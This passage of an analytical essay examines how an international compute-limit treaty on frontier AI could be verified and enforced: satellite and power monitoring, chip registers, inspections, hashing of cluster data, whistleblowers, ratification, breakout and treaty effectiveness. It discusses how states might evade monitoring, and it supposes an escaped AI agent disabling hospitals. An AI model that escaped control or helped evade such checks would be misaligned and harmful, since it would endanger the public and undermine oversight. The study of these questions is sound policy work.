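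Satellites can already observe a country without its permission. Koopmanschap and Barten think they reliably reveal sites above about 10 megawatts if nobody tries to hide them. That would suit a limit of 10^26 FLOP, because any single site too small to detect would need at least ten months to exceed it. Satellites would be almost useless for enforcing a limit of 10^24 FLOP, which a site of about 1 megawatt could exceed in a month. The stricter limit would therefore depend mainly on counting chips and on human sources.

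The 10-megawatt figure is uncertain because it comes from one study by a single researcher. His image classifier found every data centre above that size in his sample and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may do better, but a government that disguised a site would make their work harder. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

Where the power company cooperates, electricity records can help identify data centres, because they draw nearly the same power day and night. But so do cryptocurrency mines and some factories. The world has an estimated 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 0.1 megawatts, so wrongly flagging 1 per cent of them would lead to 100 to 300 needless inspections. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found no published study of how often power-based methods raise false alarms.

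A large training run can also be split between sites. Google trained its first Gemini models across several data centres, and Scher and Thiergart expect that a state could accept the extra cost of spreading a run over many small ones. Thirty sites with 1,000 chips each would have enough computing power for a training run of 10^26 operations in about 100 days, but none would stand out in overhead imagery.

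Better algorithms and chips would make the search harder every year. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the work chips do per watt grows 1.6-fold each year, on top of the threefold yearly gain from better training methods. After three years at these rates, a cheat with old chips could match the original 10^26 run with about 1,100 of them instead of 29,000. A cheat who could also get new chips would need about 0.26 megawatts instead of 29, and the equivalent of a 10^24 run would need about as much power as an electric kettle. Tracking new chips is therefore worthwhile even if some old ones stay hidden, because it denies a cheat the gain in chip efficiency.

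### Inside a declared data centre

Inspectors could already visit sites and compare the serial numbers of a random sample of chips with the register. If 1 per cent of the chips were missing or fake, checking 300 at random would reveal at least one about 95 per cent of the time.

Inspectors must also make sure the machines are real. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 American indictment of three men linked to the server maker Super Micro. Prosecutors allege that the men smuggled servers to China and showed inspectors non-working replicas with copied labels and serial-number stickers. One of them allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to check that equipment works and that their hosts are who they claim to be.

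Quarterly inspections alone would be too infrequent, because a declared site with 100,000 chips could finish a 10^26 FLOP training run in 29 days, between two visits. Cameras and seals could show that nobody had moved the chips in that time, but inspectors would need other methods to learn what the chips were computing.

Software can recognise AI training from its patterns of power and network use. Ansari reports 95 per cent accuracy in tests with cooperative data centres, but nobody has systematically tested it against operators who disguise their work. Scher and Thiergart propose limiting connections instead. A group of 128 chips could have fast internal links but only a slow link to the outside, which would be enough to send answers to users but too slow for the group to take part efficiently in a large training run. This would need only small changes to existing equipment, and inspectors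 would not have to see any code. It would suit an agreement that stopped new training but let people keep using existing models.

Chips could also report their own use. The H100 already counts its operations, but Nvidia designed the counters to find faults, and they would be weak evidence against an owner determined to cheat. A purpose-built meter might take up less than 1 per cent of a chip, but according to Ansari nobody has a working prototype. Baker and colleagues say that researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken the security features of leading chipmakers. Most hardware flaws are permanent, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. A government might also distrust a meter made in its rival's factory. Separate monitoring devices avoid the worst of these problems, because both sides can design them together and take samples apart.

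### Checking the work without seeing it

Developers will not let a rival country's inspectors copy their weights or training methods, so researchers have looked for ways to check records without the inspectors reading them. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, by Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), describes one such procedure.

1. Devices on the cables into and out of the data centre calculate a hash of the data passing through. A hash is a short number that changes if anyone alters the data, and in practice nobody can work back from it to the data.
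2. The inspectors receive the hashes, while the developer keeps the data.
3. Later, the inspectors pick some hashes at random, and the developer must send the matching data to a secure computer cluster.
4. The cluster repeats the recorded work and tells the inspectors whether the results match what the developer declared.

Baker and colleagues describe an arrangement in which both sides would guard the cluster. The inspectors would provide and protect the machines to prevent the developer from rigging the test, while the developer's side would control everything that leaves the building so that the inspectors can't remove the model.

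If a fraction *f* of the records are false, the chance that *k* random checks find at least one is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that if 0.1 per cent of records were false, 3,200 checks would detect this 96 per cent of the time, however large the data centre is. But if every record covered the same amount of work, falsifying 0.1 per cent of them at a site with 100,000 chips could hide the output of 100 chips, enough to reach 10^24 FLOP in ten months. Random checks are therefore precise enough for a limit of 10^26 FLOP and barely precise enough for 10^24.

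Cankaya and colleagues have designed only the device on the cables, which nobody has yet built. The device would make it hard to send the results of secret work out of the data centre, but would not directly prevent the work. Repeating an AI computation to check it is also difficult, because the results can differ slightly each time. A developer might also be able to invent records of training that never happened. Researchers have proposed further tests for such forgeries but have not solved the problem.

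### Testing the models

Government institutes already test what models can do, with the developers' consent. Testers verifying a treaty would also need proof that the model they tested was the one the developer used. A chip feature called confidential computing could help, because it lets a chip run only a program that both sides have approved and then sign the result. Britain's AI Security Institute has piloted this with Anthropic and OpenMined, a group that develops privacy software. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips are secure enough against a powerful state. Testers also cannot examine a model they don't know about, and current tests cannot certify that a model is safe.

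### People who know

Large AI projects need many people, any of whom might report a violation. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests copying the American financial regulator, which gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher adds that states could offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Inspectors could also interview researchers, as the Chemical Weapons Convention already allows at chemical plants.

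Governments could start all this quickly, and their intelligence agencies would not need the other side's permission. But nobody knows how likely it is to work. Western governments learned the scale of the huge Soviet biological weapons programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. A secret AI project could be much smaller, especially if AI systems did most of the research.

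Verification would depend most on people if an agreement restricted research, as MIRI's draft does. Scher cites a finding that developers needed fewer than eight H100s for about half of the new methods used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek's V3. He knows of no way to find every group of chips that small. Inspectors would instead have to rely on informants, interviews and researchers' notes. A legal ban would deter many people even without inspections. Scher guesses that frontier research would fall to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, though he calls this figure speculative.

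### How long a working system would take to build

The estimates below assume that governments want the system and pay for it.

| Method | Estimated time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Register of chips and their owners | Under a year | Scher and Thiergart |
| Location checks by reply time, against smugglers | About a year | Avellar and Grunewald |
| Location checks built into chips, against a powerful state | At least two years | Scher and Thiergart |
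| Secure location devices added to existing chips | One to two years to develop, then a year to make and fit | Scher and Thiergart |
| Demonstration model of the hashing device | A few months for a small team | Cankaya and colleagues |
| Usage meters built into new chips | 18 months to four years to develop, then four years to spread | Ansari |

A treaty that took effect in 2027 would therefore have to begin with registers, inspectors, cameras and informants. If chipmakers began work on usage meters that year, the meters would be widespread between about 2032 and 2035. By then, if the computation needed to train a model of a given ability kept falling by a factor of three each year, a developer would need hundreds or even thousands of times less than in 2027. Ansari sees the central problem as the fact that the methods a treaty most needs are also the least developed. He adds that these methods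 depend on a few companies making nearly all advanced chips, and that this concentration may not last.

Scher and Thiergart think more access can often make up for missing technology. If the chips cannot report their activity, inspectors can be stationed at the data centre. This is reasonable at declared commercial sites, but governments would resist it at military ones.

### The sceptics' case and the value of imperfect checks

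Koopmanschap and Barten provide much of the sceptics' case, although Barten has also co-written a treaty proposal. They expect that inspectors could control declared sites, by cutting the power if necessary, and track new chips. But they conclude that finding hidden sites becomes intractable as the amount of computation needed falls. The eight proposals they reviewed mostly focus on declared sites. Sceptics can fairly object that such a system would closely monitor states that comply but miss a state that cheats by hiding its sites.

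Baker and colleagues accept that no system could keep a given ability out of reach forever. They would use verification to oversee the most advanced models while others prepared defences. The delay would help if people used the time to learn how to control such models, but it would not satisfy someone who wants a permanent ban.

Checks can also deter cheating without being reliable. In the two-state game described earlier, with a 5 per cent risk of losing control, a state gets a payoff of 3 from mutual restraint and 3.75 from racing alone. If its rival detects the cheating in time and races too, the state gets −0.05. Cheating is worthwhile only if the chance of detection is below about 20 per cent. A state that puts the risk of losing control at 1 per cent has more to gain from cheating, so deterring it requires about a 44 per cent chance of detection.

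Several weak methods could together reach that level. If four methods each had a 15 per cent chance of detecting a hidden project and worked independently, the combined chance would be 48 per cent. They would not be fully independent, since a government that keeps a project secret from its own officials also makes it harder for foreign spies to find. The calculation also holds only if the rival learns of the cheating early enough to catch up. A rival that found out after the hidden project had produced a decisive system could no longer take away what the cheat had gained.

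## Obstacles to a binding agreement, and the replies

A verification system that would catch cheating is useless if a state refuses to let inspectors in. Such refusals are one reason states have mostly armed without agreed limits, even though an agreement would save them money they spend on arms races.

### What else inspectors would learn

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that arms control is rare partly because inspectors looking for banned weapons also learn things that would help in a war or an arms race. Fear of cheating is not enough to explain the rarity, they argue, because a state could prove its good faith by giving inspectors full access. An agreement needs enough access to reassure one side without endangering the other, and sometimes no level of access does both.

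They set this out in a model. Suppose a state that has promised not to arm tries to do so secretly. In each period its attempt succeeds with probability λ, and if it does not succeed, the other side detects it with probability τ. The attempt costs k, a new weapon is worth G more to the state than being caught and punished, and S is the most the other side can offer as a reward for compliance. Leaving aside the discount for later payoffs, the state complies if

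[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

With invented values of S = 10, G = 60, k = 1 and λ = 0.1, the chance of detection must be at least 44 per cent. If only λ changes, rising to 0.15, it must be at least 76 per cent. Faster secret progress therefore requires more intrusive inspection. But beyond a certain level of access, the inspecting state learns so much that it would gain more by attacking or rearming than by keeping the agreement. If detecting cheating requires more access than that, no agreement is possible.

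Iraq is their starkest case. It had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The office that hid the programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, whom the United States was trying to overthrow, and the CIA had placed people in earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections of its land and air forces partly because they would have revealed how weak it was. But the naval powers agreed to limit battleships, which spies could easily see under construction. During the first INF talks, the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised it could not accept them itself. The treaty succeeded after negotiators settled on narrower access and a sensor that could identify a banned missile without revealing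 the design of a permitted one.

An AI data centre would be hard to inspect on these terms. The same building may hold a company's most valuable model and run software for an army, and an inspector could learn how to steal the model or sabotage the army's software. Coe and Vaynman name three things that ease the problem: a trusted third party, better ways of watching from outside, and open societies. Satellites help with large sites, but China is not an open society, and Iraq's experience gives states reason to distrust third parties. Methods that check a computation without revealing it would help most, because they would do for data centres what the sensor did for missiles. These methods are unfinished.

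Other scholars focus more on what states want from an agreement. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, distinguishes the aims of disarmament, stability and advantage, and shows that the Nixon administration pursued all three in its 1972 treaty on missile defences. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, argues that the superpowers also used arms control to contain challenges to their joint dominance. The United States and China could therefore agree to limit AI for different reasons. One might fear losing control of it while the other mainly wants to keep third countries behind, which would give those countries good reason to be suspicious.

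### Telling permitted AI from forbidden AI

In a 2023 comparison of 24 technologies, the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argued that two features of a dual-use technology affect the chances of controlling it. One is how easily outsiders can tell its military uses from its civilian ones, which determines how closely they must inspect it. The other is how widely armies and the economy use it, which determines how many unrelated secrets inspectors might see.

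| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles since 1970: the superpowers agreed on limits | Warships and aircraft: states agreed on limits but relied on spying or restricted inspections |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear material: states accepted intrusive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons and satellites since 1970: attempts at arms control failed |

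Talks on anti-satellite weapons illustrate the problem in the bottom right-hand corner. In the late 1970s the Soviet Union wanted to count the American space shuttle as a weapon, since a craft that can repair a satellite can also disable one. The United States called the shuttle civilian but could not find an acceptable way to prove it. Vaynman and Volpe place AI in the same corner and expect controls on its military uses to fail for the same reason.

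The difficulty of telling military from civilian AI is a strong argument against a treaty on military AI, but it applies less directly to loss of control. A treaty could limit every large training run, whatever its purpose, so inspectors would not have to tell the two apart. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar option from the 1920s, when the powers could have made tanks easier to control by banning all motor vehicles. Violations would have been easy to see, but countries would have had to give up cars. A compute limit would also forbid useful work, and a lower limit would forbid more of it. Inspections could still expose secrets, because banks and armies use the same data centres.

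Vaynman and Volpe suggest that when capabilities are too hard to control, states should regulate behaviour instead, by watching for the effects of forbidden acts and responding to them. They acknowledge that the response comes only after the damage, which is the weakness of any red line on behaviour. But this approach avoids much of the problem for incidents that people can contain.

### Ratification and consensus

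An American president can ratify a treaty only if two-thirds of the senators present approve, or 67 if all 100 are present. Neither party has held that many seats since the 1960s. In October 1999 the Senate rejected the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which forbids all nuclear explosions, with 48 senators in favour and 51 against.

That treaty also has an unusually demanding rule on entry into force, which requires ratification by all 44 listed states with nuclear reactors. Of these, India, Pakistan and North Korea never signed. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel signed but did not ratify, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The treaty is still not in force thirty years after it opened for signature. An AI treaty that required ratification only by the United States and China would give two governments a veto instead of 44.

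The test ban has still had some effect. States built most of its worldwide network of monitoring stations without waiting for it to enter into force, and from 1999 to 2025 only North Korea openly tested a nuclear weapon. States could similarly set up chip registers and incident reporting while an AI treaty awaits ratification.

A president can also make some international agreements without a Senate treaty vote. The 1971 agreement with the Soviet Union on nuclear accidents took effect on signature, and a duty to report AI incidents could probably take the same form. Limits on weapons are harder, because American law requires either a treaty or an act of Congress. In 1972 Congress approved the first limits on long-range missiles by ordinary majorities in both houses. A limit on AI training would need legislation in any case, since a president's signature does not give officials the power to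 inspect a private company.

Agreements made without Senate approval are easier to reach but less durable. Bromund (2018), in *Why the U.S. Sometimes Supports International Treaty Enforcement*, criticises President Obama for evading the treaty process in his agreements on Iran's nuclear programme and the climate. Trump left both. But winning Senate approval can mean accepting limits on inspections. When senators approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, they insisted that no sample taken in the United States leave the country for analysis, and the law that followed lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds.

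Consensus rules can stop a text much earlier. Talks on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a further human decision, began in Geneva in 2014 under a convention whose parties decide by consensus. By the end of 2025, the delegates had a draft list of elements for an agreement but no mandate to negotiate a treaty. In November 2025, 156 states voted in a committee of the UN General Assembly in favor of finishing the list with a view to negotiations, and five voted against, including the United States and Russia. The Geneva group had until a review conference in November 2026 to complete its work, but a single objection there can block an agreement despite the 156 votes.

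States can move a blocked text to another forum. When India blocked the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty at a Geneva conference in August 1996, Australia took it to the General Assembly, which adopted it the next month by 158 votes to 3. Canada similarly moved negotiations on landmines, and a treaty was ready for signature in 14 months, though the United States, Russia and China stayed out. Other countries could still clear their own minefields without them, but an AI treaty without the United States and China would miss most frontier developers. The better way to avoid needing consensus is therefore to start with those two countries and add others later.

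### Time

Negotiators worked on the text of the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty for about two and a half years. With training methods improving threefold a year, a compute limit proposed at the start of such talks would be about 16 times too high by the end. *The WHO FCTC's lessons for addressing the commercial determinants of health*, an article about the tobacco convention, points out that treaty talks also cost a great deal, bring benefits late and may produce only an unworkable text.

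The partial test ban of 1963 was much faster. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had been negotiating since 1958 but were stuck on inspections. Early in 1963, Washington wanted seven a year on Soviet soil and Moscow offered two or three. New talks opened in Moscow on 15 July, and the delegates agreed on a text in ten days. The US Senate approved it in September by 80 votes to 19, and it took effect on 10 October. If a treaty on compute moved as quickly from the opening of talks to entry into force, its limit would loosen by only about 30 per cent in that time, at the same threefold rate.

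The negotiators were quick because they left out the part they could not settle. The treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, which each side could detect from its own territory or the open sea. It allowed underground tests because a ban on them would have required inspectors. This fits Coe and Vaynman's theory well, but it also shows that a quick agreement can have drawbacks. The two superpowers went on to carry out more tests underground than they had carried out before the treaty, and France and China stayed outside it. The five years of deadlock also helped, because by 1963 the delegates knew exactly what they disagreed about.

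In *The Three Temptations Facing the UN's First Global AI Dialogue in Geneva*, Komaitis (2026) argues that governments need cooperation on AI more than ever but have less incentive to offer it. He recalls that Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev settled little at their first meeting in 1985, but the meeting showed that rivals can hold talks before tensions ease. They signed the INF Treaty two years later. The US–China dialogue could lay similar groundwork if officials prepared definitions and draft rules before anyone needed them urgently.

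### Punishing a violation

Breakout means leaving or breaking an agreement and gaining what it forbids before others can respond. Breakout is easy with AI because a state that obeys a training limit still has its chips. With a million H100s, it could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in three days. Other states would have to respond long before the end of a three-month notice period for withdrawal, like the one in the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

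One answer to the risk of breakout is that the rival also has chips. If both sides can resume training within days, a state that expels the inspectors gains only a short lead. This makes breakout less tempting when the states are equally matched, but the threat is only that the race the treaty was meant to stop would restart. The parties could lengthen the warning time by limiting the connections between chips, so that a violator would have to rebuild its data centres before resuming training.

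Governments may also hesitate to act on a violation. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American group sceptical of arms control, argues that the United States is reluctant to confront violators because it wants to protect negotiations. The INF Treaty gives this argument some support, since the United States withdrew five years after publicly accusing Russia of a violation. An AI treaty could set deadlines for a response, but neither country is likely to accept punishment by an international body. Bromund notes that Americans tend to view treaties as contracts, which makes them wary of international enforcement.

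Ordinary sanctions would hurt a small state more than the United States or China. Cutting off chips would be more effective, but it would work slowly against a state that had stockpiled them. An essay from the Geneva Graduate Institute describes Pax Silica, an American-led coalition formed in December 2025, which links access to chips and critical minerals to political alignment. Its members could use the same controls to enforce a treaty if they supplied any country that complied, including China. As long as access depends on political alignment, a threat to cut off chips has little to do with safety.

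A stranger proposal, from *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks* (Manheim, 2026), is for states and companies to declare publicly that anyone who gains an advantage by breaking an AI agreement should lose more than they gained. The future superintelligence itself would impose the penalty. If it shared human values and knew of the declaration, it might refuse to reward those who broke the agreement to build it, and anyone considering a violation would have to take that into account. The declaration would cost almost nothing and would need no inspectors.

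But the threat depends on the system having good values, and loss of control is a danger because developers cannot guarantee that it will have them. A government might also expect to build a system that obeys it. Manheim replies that its makers could not trust a system indifferent to broken promises either. An ambitious government may not believe him, and he does not claim that the proposal is enough to ensure safety.

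In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that the threat of sabotage by rivals would deter states from making a bid for AI dominance. Rivals would begin with spying and covert cyberattacks and, if necessary, bomb data centres. They call this situation mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and say it already exists to some degree. They want governments to make it more stable by clarifying the steps of escalation and building data centres away from cities.

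The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold objects that rivals cannot reliably observe how close a project is to superintelligence, so they might attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. Unlike a nuclear attack, which is unmistakable, a large training run may produce only a better assistant for office work. Sabotage also cannot retrieve model weights that someone has already copied, and bombing a data centre could start a war between nuclear powers.

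The threat would be less dangerous as a last resort for enforcing a treaty. With agreed limits, each government would know what counts as a violation instead of having to guess at the other's red line, and inspectors could correct a false alarm before anyone acted on it. The threat would also apply to a state that believed its project was safe, so at least it does not require the two governments to agree on the danger.

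### Countries without frontier developers

A treaty between the United States and China would leave other countries free to host work it forbids, and until one is agreed, those countries have no treaty. Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr think these countries can act anyway. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises their argument that India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's members should open their combined markets only to companies that meet agreed safety requirements, including independent audits and testing before release. They could also pool money for testing centres and agree on red lines by the Geneva summit in June 2027.

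If these markets provide 30 per cent of a developer's revenue and the audits would cost it 5 per cent, the developer should comply. But a developer short of chips can sell the same computing time to American customers, so leaving the coalition's markets may cost it very little. Asterisk's *Beware the Permanent Periphery* lists such a shortage among the reasons American companies may restrict foreign access themselves. They also worry about misuse and about rivals training cheaper models on their models' answers. When Anthropic gave selected organisations access to its Mythos model in April 2026, the first list included no foreign company or government.

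Leicht argues in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* that it is unrealistic for middle powers to seek leverage over the two great powers, and that they should instead manage the use of AI at home. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* reports that, at a meeting in Ottawa in June 2026, an adviser said "nothing would happen" if Canada's prime minister called for a pause in AI development. Another participant said that worried staff at American AI companies wanted middle powers to step in.

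Market rules are most likely to work where compliance is cheap and a company can use the same procedures in every country. A duty to report serious incidents meets both conditions, and an audit of how a company contains its agents during training might too. Market rules are less likely to work for a ban on large training runs, because a developer might give up several foreign markets rather than its next model.

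The Netherlands and Taiwan have stronger leverage through the chip supply, as does South Korea, which makes much of the memory. Forethought, a research group, considers a bargain in which such countries keep supplying chips in return for access to frontier AI. Later, they could demand kill switches in American data centres in case the United States broke the agreement. They could use the same leverage to ask for safety rules. But Taiwan and South Korea depend on American military protection, which makes it hard for them to carry out a threat to withhold chips.

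A coalition could more realistically prepare standards and press the United States and China to join. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, thinks Britain could use its G20 presidency to lead on guardrails against loss of control, though it would need both countries.

### Private developers

No government built the leading models, and officials often know less about them than the companies do. A developer could lobby against ratification, which 34 US senators could block. The developer could also move work to a data centre abroad, so a treaty would have to bind both the country where a company has its headquarters and the country where its chips are.

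A state can still regulate AI that private companies own. In June 2026 an American directive required Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. The company could not check nationalities in real time, so it suspended the models for all users until the government lifted the restriction, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency*. Officials would need more technical knowledge to control how a company trains new models than to restrict who uses finished ones, but a government that can have a product withdrawn worldwide can also require a licence for a training run.

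Inspection also has legal precedents. If an American chemical company refuses to admit international inspectors, the government can ask a judge for a warrant. A treaty may even suit developers who say they would slow down if their rivals did, because it would bind the rivals too.

### How often treaties achieve their aims

Overcoming these obstacles would be worthwhile only if the treaty then worked. Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022), in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, reviewed the evidence on treaties among more than two countries. According to Hoffman's account for Democracy Without Borders, the team searched 11 databases over ten years, went through 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured a treaty's effects.

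The studies measured outcomes as different as child labour and trade, so the team converted each result to a Z-statistic, the estimated effect divided by its standard error. They then combined the 82 more rigorous studies. Poirier and Hoffman report in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that only treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved their aims. Treaties on security, human rights, the environment, humanitarian crises and maritime matters had no measurable effect overall.

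Outside trade and finance, enforcement was the only design choice that showed promise, including financial sanctions and expulsion from a treaty's institutions. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. Larger negotiating forums seemed to produce weaker treaties, perhaps because consensus among many states dilutes the text. The Convention on the Rights of the Child had the worst results and was associated with more child labour in the studies. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for diplomatic credit and face few consequences for ignoring them. A government could sign an AI treaty for the same reason and continue competing to develop advanced AI.

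These findings count against a large UN treaty without penalties, but they are weaker evidence against a pact between two rivals. The review excluded two-party agreements such as the INF Treaty and New START. The transparency rules in many large treaties rely on governments' reports about themselves, which is very different from having inspectors live outside a missile factory. It is also hard to measure what a treaty prevented. Wolfsthal (2020), in *Why Arms Control?*, argues that verified agreements between the superpowers kept the nuclear arms race from getting worse. There is no way to test this directly, but the destruction of thousands of missiles under those agreements is at least a measurable result.

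Effects were largest around the time of signature, before ratification. Poirier and Hoffman think the negotiations themselves may change how governments behave. The finding could also mean that governments sign after they have decided to change, in which case less of the effect is due to the treaty.

### After a serious accident

If an escaped agent disabled hospitals in several countries for a week before people stopped it, senators who had opposed a treaty might vote for one. Developers would find it harder to lobby against a treaty, and smaller countries would have more reason to join. The two leading governments might also agree more closely on how great the danger is, which would help with the hardest case in the race game, where only one of them is worried. Talks could then move quickly, as they did in Moscow nine months after the Cuban missile crisis.

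The accident would not make it safer to let a rival inspect data centres or easier to find chips, and a country could still break out of an agreement just as quickly. Even after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on how many inspections to allow, so they settled for a partial nuclear test ban that each could verify from outside the other's territory. An accident might even make inspection harder if governments responded by moving frontier research into military laboratories. It could also end the talks if each government blamed the other for the agent.

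Covid-19 killed millions of people, yet the World Health Organization's members did not adopt a pandemic agreement until May 2025. The United States had left the negotiations, and the members postponed the rules on sharing dangerous pathogens. *Adoption of pandemic treaty is historic*, a commentary on the agreement, notes that most existing tools for monitoring countries' preparedness are voluntary or rely on self-reporting. After an AI accident, governments would probably agree first on warning one another and on limits they could already check, and would similarly postpone intrusive inspections. Work on verification before an accident would therefore strongly influence the treaty that followed.
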